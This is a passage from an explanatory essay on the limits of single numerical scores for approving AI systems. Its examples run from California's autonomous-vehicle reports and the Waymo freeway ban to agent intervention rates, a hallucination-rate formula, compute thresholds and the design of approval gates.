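Companies have to spread the miles "throughout the operational design domain", but the rules don't specify how many must be driven on each type of road or at night. They also don't require a company to drive all the miles with the software it wants approved, or set a maximum number of failures, crashes or hard-braking events. The applicant submits its totals for these events from the previous year, and the DMV weighs them with the safety case. No total automatically qualifies or disqualifies the company.

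### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

The most consequential decision since the new rules took effect was based on a different kind of evidence. On November 11, 2026, the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, after several of its robotaxis entered sections closed for construction, and began to return in late July. In June, the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

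On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow all lanes of traffic behind them. Video of an officer swerving in front of the car spread widely online. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV concluded that "recurring incursions" into construction zones had continued despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions.

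Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

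Waymo's excellent crash record did not resolve the DMV's concern, partly because the human benchmark it is compared with leaves out freeways. A similar incursion during a driverless test would also not have appeared in most of the new reports. A car that rolls smoothly into a closed lane has not crashed or braked hard, has no safety driver to take over, and counts as immobilized only if it gets stuck. An officer on the scene could still have issued a notice.

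The DMV acted on a pattern of incidents rather than a rate. Waymo's claim that the incidents were "isolated" would be easier to assess if the company published how many closures its cars had passed correctly, but the DMV didn't need that figure to see that the earlier fixes had not solved the problem. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so a single flaw may have caused three of them to enter the same closure. That makes the three entries a poor basis for estimating a rate, but it also gives reason to expect the same flaw in the rest of the fleet.

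For a hazard to be imminent under the new rules, there must be "a substantial likelihood" of severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating, but nobody needs to have been hurt already. The rules also let the DMV restrict driving on a single type of road, whereas in 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely.

The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter also reports that the DMV had given no date for a decision when the restriction became public in mid-November. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over just before a closed lane, Waymo will again have to judge whether the car would have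 stopped by itself.

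## What the case teaches about using one score to approve AI systems

California's reports have become an example in the debate about how to evaluate AI. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues use them to argue that data a company collects for a regulator, or to monitor its own product, are not automatically valid for comparing systems. Their argument is conceptual. They test no system and estimate no safety rate, and they write that further research is needed on how well their proposal would work outside driving.

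### Five mismatches and a contract

Even when a company counts something accurately, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the count. Lin and colleagues sort the possible mismatches into five kinds. The table's examples come from the California record.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The count doesn't measure the quality that the claim is about | Readers treat takeovers as a measure of crash risk |
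| Exposure | The systems had different opportunities to fail | One company drives downtown, another in the suburbs |
| Domain | The claim covers conditions in which nobody measured the system | A crash record from city streets serves as evidence about freeways |
| Capture | People notice, classify or log the events differently | Apple counts nearly every takeover, then only "important" ones |
| Governance | Whoever controls the data has a stake in the result | A company runs the simulation that decides whether its own car would have crashed |

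Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", a statement of assumptions that an evaluator writes before interpreting any data. It begins with the claim being tested. If the claim is that a company's driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets of San Francisco, then the outcome has to be injury crashes, the exposure has to be driverless miles, and the domain has to be those streets. The evaluator also has to say how injuries are recorded for both groups, who chose the human benchmark, and who else can repeat the calculation. Miles per disengagement fails the first condition because it doesn't count injury crashes. Waymo's comparison of its rider-only crashes with a human benchmark meets most of the conditions.

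The company that operates a system usually has the best data about it and also the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues call this the access-independence tension. Their example is Waymo's crash studies, which required mileage that only Waymo had. They would still include operators, but want them to publish their definitions and methods, and want outsiders to replicate or audit the work where possible.

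They also argue that developers and regulators should decide what to record before a system is in use, because some information can't be recovered later. One example is the number of miles driven on each type of road, which California never asked for on its form.

The contract lists what an evaluator must state, but not how much mismatch is tolerable. On a strict reading, no two deployed systems would be comparable. Waymo's crash comparison also has mismatches, but the 82 percent reduction is too large to be explained by them. An evaluator therefore has to disclose each mismatch and estimate how much it could change the result.

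### How often people step in for AI agents

In today's AI industry, the closest counterpart to a disengagement is a human intervening in the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, largely by itself. AI companies have begun to publish figures on these interventions because they want to know how much of their own research agents can take over.

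OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, contains one such figure. Of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Google DeepMind's figure, published a month before OpenAI's report, sounds much worse. About 88 percent of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

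OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured different things, so the rates of human involvement found by subtraction (54 percent and 88 percent, respectively) do not show that OpenAI's agents are better. OpenAI counted tasks of a certain length that researchers had decided to hand to an agent, while Google DeepMind counted code changes. A person who sets an agent a task and then leaves it alone has not intervened by OpenAI's measure, but may well have "steered" by Google DeepMind's.

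A hypothetical laboratory could truthfully report that its agents complete 46 percent of tasks unaided and that 88 percent of its code changes need a human. Its staff and agents might make 1,000 code changes in a month. During that month, researchers give the agents 100 tasks of two to four hours, and the agents finish 46 unaided. Each of those 46 tasks produces two code changes, for a total of 92, and the agents make another 28 small repairs without help. The agents therefore made 120 changes on their own, and people were involved in the other 880.

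Neither company presented its figure as a ranking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats human involvement as part of a broader finding that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end.

OpenAI's own trend is more informative than the comparison, but it has the same weakness as Waymo's. The mix of city and suburban miles distorted the driving figures, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a team did only those two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring rose from 20 to 60 percent, its overall success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent even if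 the agents stayed the same.

The mix can also shift toward harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If users give an agent harder tasks as it improves, its rate of unaided success may not rise.

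Some press coverage repeated an error familiar from the disengagement rankings. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the 25 percent as a finding that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But an agent that did not complete a task alone may still have completed it with a little help. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed human intervention. OpenAI's unaided rate for that band was 35 percent in October. If Kahn's ratio still held then, agents were completing more than 70 percent of those tasks, including the ones that needed human help.

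Anthropic, another AI company, uses a third measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time a person would need, and some of its ratings come from Claude itself. The same month's work at one company could therefore give three quite different percentages under the three definitions.

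Anthropic has also studied how often users interrupt an agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Newcomers to its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, even though they evidently trusted it more. They did so in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newcomers, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

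If that is right, a rising interruption rate can mean better supervision. A company that counted each interruption as the agent's failure, and tried to reduce interruptions for that reason, would push its most skilled users to intervene less. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, Claude paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. A score that counted those pauses as failures would favor an agent that guessed instead of asking.

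### A hallucination rate that can rise as a model improves

A score can mislead even when nobody disputes what happened in any single case. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and reports a "hallucination rate" in articles such as *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most readers would take this to be the share of answers that are false. The firm calculates something else:

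hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not answer correctly

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. Two invented models, each given the same 100 questions, show the effect:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 10 |
| Questions declined | 4 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 6% | 10% |
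| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 6% | 17% |

X's hallucination rate is three times Y's, yet X gives fewer wrong answers, and someone who relies on an answer from X is less likely to be misled. If X learned the four answers it had declined to give, it would be more useful and no less truthful, but its rate would rise to 100 percent because all six of its remaining failures would be wrong guesses. Waymo's filings had a similar problem once the company moved its easier driving into paid service.

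The rate is a good measure only of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a researcher asks only about obscure matters that neither model has learned, and both models behave as they did in the test. Out of 100 such questions, X would invent about 60 answers and Y about 20, so the researcher should choose Y. Someone asking ordinary questions like those in the test should choose X, so no ranking by this rate can be right for both users.

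X's 60 percent also comes from only ten questions. If those ten were a random sample of what X doesn't know, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 percent. The better a model does, the fewer failures there are for calculating its rate.

### What a compute threshold triggers

The intervention figures and the hallucination rate are reported, but they don't determine whether a company may release a model. Two laws do impose duties based on a number, the amount of computation used in training.

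The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation for the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets one ten times higher, at 10^26, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Three invented models fall on different sides of the two lines:

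| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU threshold? | Over California's? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. But a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a model that is below the threshold.

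In California, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Neither law bans a model for exceeding the threshold or certifies one for falling below it.

Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* why the amount of computation used to train a model suits this limited role. It tends to rise with the model's capabilities, a developer can estimate it before training, and it is cheap to measure and fairly hard to disguise. They recommend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

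The threshold also has clear limits. The number of operations doesn't measure what a model learned, which safeguards surround it, or who can use it. Training methods improve, so a later model can do more with the same computation. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, keeping much of the larger model's ability while staying under the threshold. These limits would make the threshold unfit for certifying safety. Because it only identifies whom regulators should question first, they are instead reasons to keep it under review, as both laws provide.

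### What a score needs before it can serve as a gate

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before it can move to wider testing, release or use. A gate needs much better evidence than a trigger for scrutiny does, because reviewers might not examine the system again once it has passed.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to write changes to its payment software. Engineers review every change and correct one in 50. The managers propose letting the agent work without review once the engineers correct no more than one change in 1,000. This rule looks objective, and like miles per disengagement, it is based on how often people intervene.

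The bank should first write down the claim that the score is meant to support. For example, the claim might be that the agent's unreviewed changes to the payment software will cause outages no more often than changes by the bank's own engineers. This specifies a harm, a comparison and a limited field of work. No measurement could contradict the claim that "the agent is reliable", because it leaves out all three.

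Next, the bank needs a fixed definition of a correction. An engineer who rewrites a comment and one who prevents a double payment have both altered the agent's work. If the bank decides in June to count only "important" corrections, the rate will fall, as Apple's did. If the definition has to change, the bank should count under both versions for a while so that it can link the old figures to the new ones. California did not provide for such an overlap in 2026.

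The changes used to measure the agent's correction rate must match the work that approval would allow. If the agent has mostly updated text on web pages, a low correction rate there shows little about how it would handle the code that moves money. The bank can report the rate separately for each kind of change, then weight the results by the mix it expects after approval. It also needs enough cases. By the rule used earlier for Tesla's 12.2 miles, the bank would need about 3,000 changes with no corrections to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If the agent makes 500 changes a month and its developer replaces the underlying model every three months, each version will make only 1,500 changes, too few to establish that limit.

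Someone outside the team seeking approval should check how the team classified the events. That person has to sample from the changes marked as clean, because a list of reported corrections doesn't show the ones left out. If the team failed to report a correction in 5 percent of the changes it marked as clean, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

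Access is harder to arrange than the arithmetic suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Any independent check of a gate should include at least that right, so that readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. They could never tell this from a California filing.

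Miles per disengagement most clearly failed the requirement that there be evidence the score predicts harm. The bank has an advantage over a car company in gathering this evidence, because it can run the agent's original changes, without the engineers' corrections, in a copy of the payment system. Suppose it tests 2,000 changes, of which engineers had corrected 40. Two of those 40 would have caused an outage, and so would six of the 1,960 that the engineers had passed. The engineers had therefore corrected only a quarter of the dangerous changes, and 38 of their 40 corrections were to changes that would not have caused an outage. The managers would learn that they can infer very little from a falling correction rate about what will happen when the engineers stop reviewing changes.

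That test also removes the penalty for caution. If the score counts corrections, an engineer who knows that managers want a lower number has a reason to let a doubtful change through, which is an example of Goodhart's law. She can intervene as often as she likes without affecting a score based on what the agent's original change would have done. Stopping to ask should not lower the agent's score either. Google ran simulations for the same purpose, but it had to guess how a cyclist would have reacted. Testing on a copy of a payment system involves less guessing, though it may still miss failures that only real customers cause.

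Finally, the bank should decide in advance what will make the score invalid. This should include a new model, a new kind of task, a change in the definition, and a period in which outages increase while the score stays good. A test can also stop being useful because nearly every system passes it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, describes how most of the company's tests of whether a model could work autonomously had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic then relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anyone who uses a test to approve systems should therefore have a replacement ready,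 or agree to approve nothing until there is one.

Few scores will meet all of these conditions, but a score used only to decide when to ask questions doesn't have to. Training computation is clearly defined and fairly easy to check, but only loosely connected to harm. That is acceptable for this purpose because a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a delay before regulators notice a smaller model, whereas a mistake in approving a system puts an unsafe one into use.

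### The case for numerical gates

People who favor numerical gates can reply that expert judgment is worse, because experts can be vague, inconsistent or under pressure. California's DMV can refuse a permit because of an "unreasonable risk" that its rules never define. Companies can't plan around such a standard, and courts and the public can hardly check whether the DMV applied it equally to two applicants. The survey of 16 employees supports this argument even better. Those employees may have judged honestly, but they worked for the company whose model they were judging, and outsiders can't reproduce their judgments.

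There is also good evidence that simple formulas often beat expert judgment. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did so in only 6 to 16 percent.

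But researchers had tested those formulas against what later happened to the patients, who didn't decide which symptoms counted. No one had tested miles per disengagement this way, and companies controlled what went into it. The measure still depended on judgment, because it rested on thousands of decisions about what to report, but a precise-looking figure hid those decisions. An expert panel that had to give its reasons might have been easier to check.

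A number can be predictable, checkable and hard to manipulate without measuring safety. California's new minimum of 50,000 test miles has all three qualities. A company knows exactly what it must do, and falsifying the mileage would be risky, but meeting the minimum is little evidence of how often a car will injure someone.

The argument for numerical limits is strongest when a company sets them before the results arrive. A company that has spent two years on a system will find reasons why a disappointing result doesn't matter, and its experts will probably find some of them persuasive. If it has already promised to halt at a certain rate of serious incidents, it at least has to break that promise openly to continue. So it makes sense to set numerical limits for events that outsiders can observe, such as injuries or outages, and to let experts weigh the rest. If the experts want to override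 a limit, they should have to publish their reasons.

### Stopping a system and approving one

A score may be good enough to justify stopping an AI system but useless for approving one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 are dangerous. A test flags 12 of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, 4 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 16 flagged systems, 75 percent are dangerous, which is ample reason to stop them and investigate. Of the 84 that pass, 8 are dangerous. That is nearly one in ten, about half the original rate of one in five, but hardly anyone would put a driverless car on the road on that evidence.

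A pass is even weaker evidence of safety when developers can retake the test. Suppose they may take it up to three times, and each result is independent. A dangerous system passes a single attempt 40 percent of the time, so about 16 of the 20 dangerous systems will pass at least once, as will nearly all the safe ones. About one in six approved systems would then be dangerous, which is barely better than with no test. An approval test needs a limit on attempts or a rule that earlier failures stay on the record.

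A bad score is a good reason to stop a system only if the test rarely flags safe ones. Suppose careful supervision made the test flag 48 of the 80 safe systems as well as 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. Then 12 of the 60 flagged systems would be dangerous, which is the same one in five as among all 100, so the flag would carry no information. Miles per disengagement may have been almost this uninformative, because cautious drivers, difficult routes and honest reporting all made a company look worse. Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement justified asking the company what had happened, but not automatically banning its cars.

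An automatic ban would also have given every company a stronger reason to keep its count low. The EU's approach to training computation suggests a better way to use an unreliable measure. A company that exceeds the EU's threshold has to explain itself, and regulators can accept its explanation. In California, the DMV could have asked every company whose rate worsened sharply for its recordings and its instructions to safety drivers. A company could then have used this evidence to show that its drivers were being cautious.
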